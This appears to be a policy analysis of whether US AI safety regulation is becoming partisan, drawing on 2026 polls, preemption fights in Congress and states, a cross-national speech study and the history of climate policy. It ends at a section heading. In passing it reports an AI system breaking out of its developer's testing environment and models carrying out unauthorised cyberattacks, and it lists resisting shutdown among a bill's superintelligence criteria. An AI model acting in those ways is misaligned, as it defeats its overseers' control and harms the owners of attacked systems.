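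Later polls show a hint of division over data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a group of survey researchers, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed local data centres in August. A Quinnipiac University poll in late September put the figures at 85 and 55 per cent, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Republican opposition had hardly changed since July. Democratic opposition looked much higher, as one would expect if Democratic candidates' campaigns against data centres were influencing their supporters. But the polls aren't strictly comparable, because a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a data centre.

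On AI policy more broadly, the size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. Gaps are small in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group; in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026); and in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of unclear sponsorship. They are larger in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), which covers only Georgia; in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC; and in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, on a survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

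| Source and date in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters, online | Prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters, online | Want a formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Fox News, May 15–18 | Voters | Put protecting the public interest first | 83% | 77% |
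| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 1,007 likely voters, online | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 7–15 | 1,000 likely Georgia voters, by telephone | Want more government regulation, not self-regulation | 82% | 61% |
| Los Angeles Times, October | Adults | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
| The Pulse of NH, October | Adults | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
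| The Pulse of NH, October | Adults | AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The gaps are small partly because some questions set safety against an unattractive alternative. The AI Policy Institute's "no regulation" option made AI users solely responsible for illegal activity, and only 8 per cent of voters chose it. Annenberg asked whether the government had done enough, which is partly a question about the people in charge. With Trump in office, a Republican who wants strong rules may be reluctant to say that the government has done too little.

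The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible", but this finding is somewhat uncertain because the respondents came from opt-in web panels and the results by age conflict with three other polls. The Institute found that concern about AI rose steeply with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those 65 and over, while the Annenberg, AP-NORC and ABC polls all found the youngest adults more negative than the oldest. Different wording may account for some of the conflict, but the finding on party still needs support from other evidence.

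Some of that support comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. It found that 86 per cent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed this. The question is useful because it mentions a drawback, whereas most poll questions about safety do not. The result also limits how divided the parties can be. If Republicans made up 30 per cent of the sample and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, more than half of Republicans would still have supported them.

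Surveys that give people more information also find support in both parties. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answer. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that its AI proposals, including government tests for programs that make critical decisions, won two-thirds support in both parties in nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed.

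### The exception of China

Republicans and Democrats differ more clearly about competition with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead. A single poll cannot show that the two sides have moved apart, so it does not establish the headline's claim that fear of China drives polarisation.

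Support for caution was far higher in another poll. Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox presented caution as a way to manage risks to the United States, while Politico asked respondents to consider that caution might let another country take the lead. The polls were also nine months apart, and news in that time may have changed opinions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording.

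Democrats and Republicans also disagree about working with other governments. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Yet the Maryland surveys found that large majorities in both parties supported an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Republicans may object more to limits that bind only Americans than to limits on AI in general. If so, an opponent of safety rules could divide the public more easily by talking about China than by denying that AI is dangerous.

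### Trump's influence and trust in the parties

Voters divide more sharply over AI when a pollster names Trump. In *Trump and AI*, Democrats and Republicans differed by only seven points on putting safety before innovation, but by 36 points on Trump's handling of AI, which 4 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans approved of. Most of the larger gap probably reflects what people already thought of Trump, since his overall approval was 4 per cent among Democrats and 77 per cent among Republicans. To detect hostility caused by AI itself, pollsters would have to ask how voters feel about people who disagree with them on AI. The 2026 polls concentrated on policies, politicians and data centres, so they provide almost no evidence of such hostility.

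The same poll suggests that many Republicans did not know Trump's position on AI in mid-September. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42 per cent of Republicans chose innovation, 28 per cent chose safety and 30 per cent were unsure, although he had spent much of that week denouncing people who warn of AI disaster. Most Republicans had not adopted his view of state laws either. In June, six months after his executive order against those laws, only 20 per cent told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI.

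A pollster could test Trump's influence directly by repeating Cohen's experiment. Half the Republicans in a survey, chosen at random, would read a description of a yearly audit, and the other half would read the same description with a sentence saying that Trump opposes it. If support were 70 per cent in the first group and 50 per cent in the second, the added sentence would have lowered support by 20 percentage points. An ordinary poll cannot separate the effect of Trump's position from the effect of everything else voters have heard.

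Polls also differ on which party voters trust more on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that Republicans led by 42 to 40 per cent in a New York Times/Siena poll, a lead within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 per cent. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on 1,074 likely voters in mid-September, also gives Democrats a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an edge.

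The Democratic share is almost the same in the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls, so nearly all the difference is in the Republican share. One possible reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents were more willing to choose neither party. Thirteen per cent volunteered that there was no difference between the parties and 16 per cent gave no opinion, a total of 29 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the New York Times/Siena poll.

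Timing may matter too, because the New York Times/Siena interviews ended on September 13, the day before Trump responded to the growing alarm about AI, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Some voters may have turned against his party afterwards. But Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead on AI was about the same as the party's 12-point lead in the race for the House, so it may only reflect general support for Democrats, and neither party yet has a reliable advantage on AI.

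### How much AI counted in the election

Of the four kinds of polarisation, rising salience has the best evidence, although its size is easy to exaggerate. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in a November NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise finds that they were a major factor for over half of voters. Both findings may come from the same poll, since CBS News said in 2025 that the research company SSRS had conducted a single poll for CBS, NBC and four other news organisations.

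Two months earlier, fewer than 1 per cent of voters in the New York Times/Siena poll had named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Both results can be right, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call the economy, immigration and data centres all major factors. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Marquette University poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

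In the exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans, according to MeriTalk. Separately, Democratic candidates won 65 per cent of the vote among people of any party who gave that answer. Campaigners can easily mistake the second figure for proof that AI won votes for Democrats.

Democratic candidates could lead among voters who call AI a major factor even if AI had changed nobody's mind. In a sample of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans who always vote for their own party, 65 per cent of the Democrats and 39 per cent of the Republicans might call AI a major factor. Democratic candidates would then win 65 of that group's 104 votes, or 62.5 per cent.

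The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences. This makes it more plausible that the issue affected some votes, but people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican. The economy better explains the overall result. CBS News (2026) reports that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and that the election was largely a judgement on Trump.

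### Data centres, jobs and frontier safety

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules, because opponents often object to environmental harm or higher utility bills, which SB 53 would not reduce. When the August survey asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democratic opponents cited the environment almost twice as often as Republican opponents, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general.

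The wording of the question matters here too. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them without any AI rules, and 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. Some voters may have been choosing job protections rather than AI safety, because the guardrails in the question included measures such as worker retraining, which no frontier safety law provides.

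Fear for jobs is also widespread, and it also has little to do with the laws. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and roughly as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried that self-driving trucks would replace him. A law against catastrophic risk would help him only if it also slowed the technology down.

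Hacking is the public worry closest to what the laws cover. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent of adults, including majorities in every party group, saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks on a catastrophic scale. A politician who wants rules for frontier models could therefore appeal to a fear that both parties' supporters share. But a politician who only wants to be seen acting on AI could please most of the same voters by voting to halt new data centres, without regulating frontier models.

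## Whether the parties are divided in government

Voters in both parties may want safety rules, but a federal law needs legislators who will vote together. The fight over preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws, is the best test of whether they will. Politicians can easily praise both safety and innovation, but they have to choose between them when they vote on preemption. The only American statutes on frontier safety are state laws, so overriding them without a replacement would leave no binding rules. If AI had become a party issue in government, nearly all Republicans would support preemption and nearly all Democrats would oppose it.

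### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill. Senators cannot filibuster a budget bill of this kind, so Republicans could have enacted the moratorium without Democratic votes. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, spent weeks revising it to fit the Senate's rules. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and that some disliked the risk to popular internet grants.

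Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with Cruz over a five-year version of the state AI moratorium and then abandoned the deal. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), she joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

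The senators had different reasons. Blackburn praised the states for protecting children online and entertainers from AI imitations, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Her own state had passed a law against copying musicians' voices the year before. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and said the vote would let the parties work together on a federal framework.

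None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk, and no state had a frontier safety law at the time. The vote is good evidence that senators would not block state AI laws for a decade without replacing them, but weak evidence of how they would vote on a narrower override that came with federal rules. Cantwell's statement suggests some opponents of the moratorium might accept such an override.

The tally also exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, the moratorium was almost certain to lose, and a senator who favoured it gained little by voting for it. Cruz voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Republican leaders also could not easily fight for it. Inside Privacy notes that the budget bill then passed by 51 to 50 on the vice president's casting vote, so losing one more Republican over AI could have defeated the bill.

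### Preemption without a statute

Later in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Legislators left it out after substantial resistance from both parties, according to *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a guide to the new Congress by the law firm Jones Walker.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reports. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in a federal broadband programme. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funds. Democrats opposed the order, as did some Republicans in Trump's MAGA movement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion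 Draft* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which might have tested the government's argument in court, but legislators replaced the act before any judge ruled.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It partly addressed the objections of the previous July. It called on Congress to protect children, respect intellectual property and prevent a surge in electricity costs, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Jones Walker adds that states could have continued to enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights. But none of the requests the Associated Press lists would require developers to prevent a catastrophe, so legislators who wanted frontier safety rules had little reason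 to accept the framework.

### A bill from both parties

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. According to LawAI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with the support of two more members from each party. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not those on how people use them.

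Some of the sharpest criticism came from Trahan's fellow Democrats. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, who include Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two technology trade associations supported the draft.

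The FRONTIER Act, which the same six members introduced on July 23, has a narrower override. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. State laws protecting minors would remain in force. The bill therefore addresses much of Blackburn's case for the states, but it would displace the main duties in the laws that safety advocates had won.

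In return, those advocates would get federal audits and emergency powers that no state law provides. The sponsors quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) supported the bill for different reasons. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked the exemption for start-ups. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect, but wanted something that could pass.

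*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. That month Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, in which the companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press reports that the accord did not rule out regulation, but that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A Republican who disliked the FRONTIER Act could now argue that the companies had already promised part of what it required, although nobody can enforce that promise.

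Democrats won both chambers in the November election, so from January Trahan will not need Republican votes to get a bill through the House. On November 19 she published a new summary that calls for floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version also expands incident reporting and requires audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

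If the federal law required companies to report incidents within 15 days, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline under the July bill. Under a federal floor, New York could keep that deadline, but the federal one would replace a state deadline of 30 days. Companies would still have to obey every state rule stricter than the federal one, so a floor would deny them most of the uniformity they wanted from a federal law. A floor is also hard to apply, because a state might set a shorter deadline but require reports of fewer kinds of incident, and a court or an official would have to decide whether that law was stronger or weaker overall.

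Obernolte's reluctance is weak evidence that Republicans have turned against safety rules. The July bill gave him a single national standard in exchange for new federal duties. The rewrite adds to those duties and removes much of the standard.

### Utah's HB 286

The clearest conflict between the White House and a state over frontier safety was within the Republican Party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, wrote HB 286, a bill much like California's SB 53, with the same computing threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would have gone further than SB 53 by also requiring large developers to have a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could be expected to use.

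A House committee, including its Republican members, approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill then died in the Senate, while Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

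Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 in the Republican primary on June 23. The result shows that a Republican could defy Trump's White House on AI and still win a Republican primary comfortably. It doesn't show that HB 286 helped him. No published poll appears to show how many voters knew about the bill, and Fiefia had other achievements to run on, including a law that lets people move their data from one social media service to another. Other legislators may notice both that he won the primary and that his bill failed.

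He plans to introduce the bill again. Despite his fight with the White House, he does not oppose all federal preemption. In June he signed a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year override in the Great American AI Act. But Keith reports that he would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wants states to keep their authority over matters such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Taken literally, that would leave most of what HB 286 covers to the federal government. He objects to the override partly because Congress has passed nothing and he regards three years as "a lifetime in AI".

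### The divisions within each party

Some Republicans, including Trump and Cruz, see regulation as a threat to economic growth and to the American lead over China, and this group controls federal policy. Others, including Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri, distrust the large technology companies. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create grounds for suing developers and operators when their AI agents hack into computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

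Hostility to large technology companies does not always lead to support for frontier safety rules. A yearly audit of biological and cyber risks does little to address the concerns of a senator who cares mainly about children and musicians. She might vote against preempting state laws and still have no interest in the laws themselves. Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin hold in some ways the opposite position, because they accept federal duties on the largest developers but want to override the states.

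Democrats disagree about how far to go. In September Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The Associated Press reports that today's models already write their developers' code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so the bill's effect would depend largely on how regulators applied these criteria. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has offered his own plan for a ban.

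Other Democrats want narrower laws. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Mark Warner of Virginia wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, to lead a process for testing models. Cantwell proposes that incidents be reported promptly. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and enters the House in January, supports independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

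Supporters of a ban can vote for these measures as a first step, and El-Sayed's plan includes mandatory reporting of security breaches. Preemption is harder to compromise on. Trahan and Peters backed a bill to override state laws, while Lieu rejected the draft that led to it. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said "We need to get Jay's legislation done" at the same September conference where Obernolte spoke.

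In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, will lead it. Lau and colleagues report that it already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills, investigate the causes of serious AI failures and brief Congress on them. But a caucus is a voluntary group that cannot send bills to the floor or issue subpoenas, and two dozen members are about 6 per cent of the House. The caucus may be most useful as a place for Republicans to work on safety without joining a Democratic campaign.

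### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, counting the independents who sit with them. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

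| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding the four Republican senators needed to end a filibuster looks possible because the issue already divides the party, but finding 11, and 31 in the House, to override a Republican president's veto is much harder. Division among Democrats raises these numbers. If six Democratic senators rejected a bill because it overrode state laws, its supporters would need ten Republicans to end a filibuster. If the sponsors won the six back by making the bill a federal minimum that states could exceed, they might lose Republicans who wanted a single national standard.

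Investigations don't need Republican votes, because committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But Democrats are arguing among themselves over whether to create a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

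Congress also decides what federal agencies may spend. Jones Walker points out that it could pay for more technical staff at NIST, or weaken Executive Order 14365 without repealing it by restricting money for lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump could veto a spending bill too, but agencies run short of money without one, so both sides have a reason to bargain that they lack on a separate AI bill. The Senate can also reject or delay Trump's nominees to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

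The outgoing Republican Congress sits until early January and could still attach preemption to a bill that has to pass. Government funding expires on December 11, and members are also finishing the defence bill. On December 4 the Associated Press reported that legislators had not agreed whether federal limits should override state ones.

At a conference on December 1, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Alan Butler, whose privacy group EPIC opposes broad preemption, did not expect one either. Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, is more hopeful. She told the Associated Press that public interest and the growing number of state laws create "real dealmaking potential". Jones Walker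 thinks that security standards for AI agents have the best chance, because they resemble ordinary cybersecurity rules. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have already proposed such a bill.

If Congress does nothing, the number of state laws may well grow, because Democrats took full control of six more states in November.

### How parties in other countries talk about AI

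The American fight involves two parties and one unusual president, but *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides evidence from many party systems. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for words connected with AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 candidates. A language model picked out the 5,317 that linked AI to work and recorded whether each described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done.

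The model did not have the speaker's party label, so its coding of the speaker's position could not rely on that label. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model's coding of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time. On 190 speeches that the researchers chose largely for their difficulty, agreement with a second person fell to 85.8 per cent.

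Hardly any parties argued about compensating workers who lose out, although economists and political scientists had expected them to. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 per cent involved helping AI to spread through investment and support for adoption, 22 per cent regulating or restricting it, 21 per cent training and 2 per cent compensation. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that the parties' positions range from enabling AI to regulating it.

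| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | What they mostly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enabling about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Enabling |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of speeches, a threat in about a third | Enabling |

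A speech could mention both a threat and an opportunity, so the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.

Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as business-friendly conservatives do, which is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Trump fits this pattern, but Republicans are split, and Hawley does not. An average for a whole party family can hide such a split because a few critics barely change it.

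Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government are more inclined to enable AI than parties in opposition, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. Some of the Democrats' present enthusiasm for rules may therefore come from being out of the White House, and could fade if they won it back. The comparison can't establish this, because it does not isolate how a given party changes when it takes office.

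The study is only indirect evidence on frontier safety. It measures what politicians say, and parties often vote differently from how they speak once they have to bargain. Speeches about AI and work were also rare, at about one in 285, so most parties may not yet have a firm position. The speeches in favour of regulation had little to do with catastrophe. The largest group of them, at 36 per cent, concerned copyright, the media and creative workers, concerns that were also part of Blackburn's case against the moratorium. The sample would exclude a speech that called for audits to prevent a biological attack but never mentioned jobs.

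## How far climate policy is a guide

People who expect AI safety rules to meet political resistance often compare them with climate policy. Climate change and AI both pose dangers that cross borders, and experts warned of both before most people had seen any harm. Reducing either danger costs companies money now and benefits everyone later. American climate policy became hard to pass and bitterly partisan, and they argue that AI safety policy will too.

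The argument from climate policy works only if climate bills failed because of features they share with AI regulation. If the bills failed because nearly every household burns fuel, or because they threatened to ruin coal companies, a law that covers eight AI developers may pass more easily.

Writers who accept the comparison disagree about its lesson. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both problems have solutions but lack the political will. The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* blames polarisation partly on climate activists, who took sides on so many other issues that sceptical Republicans saw climate policy as part of a left-wing package. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigning taught him not to trust industry.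 Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is more hopeful, because decades of conferences and partial measures brought progress, and solar power is now cheaper than coal.

### How climate change became a party issue

American politicians of both parties once promised to act on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned in 1988 on fighting the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions. Voters weren't divided by party either. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) reports that 46 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans told Gallup in 1998 that the effects of global warming had already begun.

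The Senate also looked united in July 1997, when it passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95 to 0 before the Kyoto climate talks. The sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Senate advised President Clinton not to sign any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to cut emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it.

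Senators could support the resolution because they opposed any limit on emissions, or because they wanted China and India to accept limits as well. House members had to decide whether to limit American emissions in June 2009, when they voted 219 to 212 for a bill that would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Of those who voted, 83 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans supported it. The Senate never voted on the bill.

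The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to keep state AI laws was better for regulation than its 1997 vote, which made a climate treaty less likely. But it is no better as a predictor of later policy, because in both cases senators rejected something for a mixture of reasons and did not commit to an alternative.

A lopsided vote can also be a sign of lasting agreement. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 83 to 0. In 2022, when climate policy was already deeply partisan, 21 Republicans helped to approve an extension of the treaty by 69 to 27. Both votes were for specific limits on chemicals that a few companies made and could replace. The content of a measure is a better guide to future support than the size of the vote for it.

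Meanwhile voters had moved apart. The table shows how many people told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. It combines figures from Guber, from McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, and from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
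|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | 1 point, with Republicans higher |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

The Republican share fell by 12 points between 2008 and 2010. In those years Barack Obama took office and Congress considered carbon trading, but the country was also in a recession, and leaked emails had led to accusations that climate scientists manipulated data. The polls don't show how much each of these contributed to the fall. Guber found that by 2010 Democrats and Republicans were further apart on the environment than on any other subject Gallup asked about, including health care and immigration.

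The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. When Gallup asks whether human activity or natural changes cause warming, 90 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans now choose human activity. The Pew Research Center also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they aren't sure, and its figures are about 75 and 21 per cent, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*.

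The fairest comparison between climate change and AI uses questions about what the government should do. In March 2026, 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans told Pew that they wanted more federal action on climate change, a gap of 56 points. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) adds that the gap has not been below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question. When Annenberg asked last summer whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, the gap was 22 points. AI is therefore much less partisan than climate change is today, although climate change was also much less partisan in 1998.

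Partisanship has also made climate policy easy to reverse. Democrats passed the country's largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut many of its subsidies in their 2025 budget law.

### Free-riding between countries

For a long time most scholars explained weak climate policy by free-riding. Suppose a country could spend $100 billion on cutting emissions and prevent $300 billion of damage worldwide. If 15 per cent of that damage would have happened at home, the country avoids $45 billion of damage and ends up $55 billion worse off, although the world is $200 billion better off. Each country therefore prefers to let the others pay. The remedy would be a treaty that makes each country's cuts depend on everyone else's.

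In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed the evidence for the free-riding theory, including archives and interviews, and found it weak given the theory's influence. They think conflict within countries over who gains and who loses explains climate politics better. Many governments have priced carbon or restricted emissions without waiting for others. Free-riding also fails to explain why Americans divide by party over climate policy, since Democrats and Republicans would benefit equally if other countries cut emissions.

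A cheap AI safety rule can be worth passing even if rival countries don't restrain their own developers, so free-riding need not be the main obstacle to such rules. Opponents come close to arguing that the United States should wait for China, and the first condition in the Byrd–Hagel resolution reflected the same complaint about developing countries. In the earlier invented example, a rule costs six companies $120 million a year and saves $500 million. Even if three-quarters of that saving went to other countries, the United States would keep $125 million, slightly more than the rule costs. Free-riding is a more serious problem for a long pause in AI development, which would cost far more and might let another country take the lead.

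### Owners with something to lose

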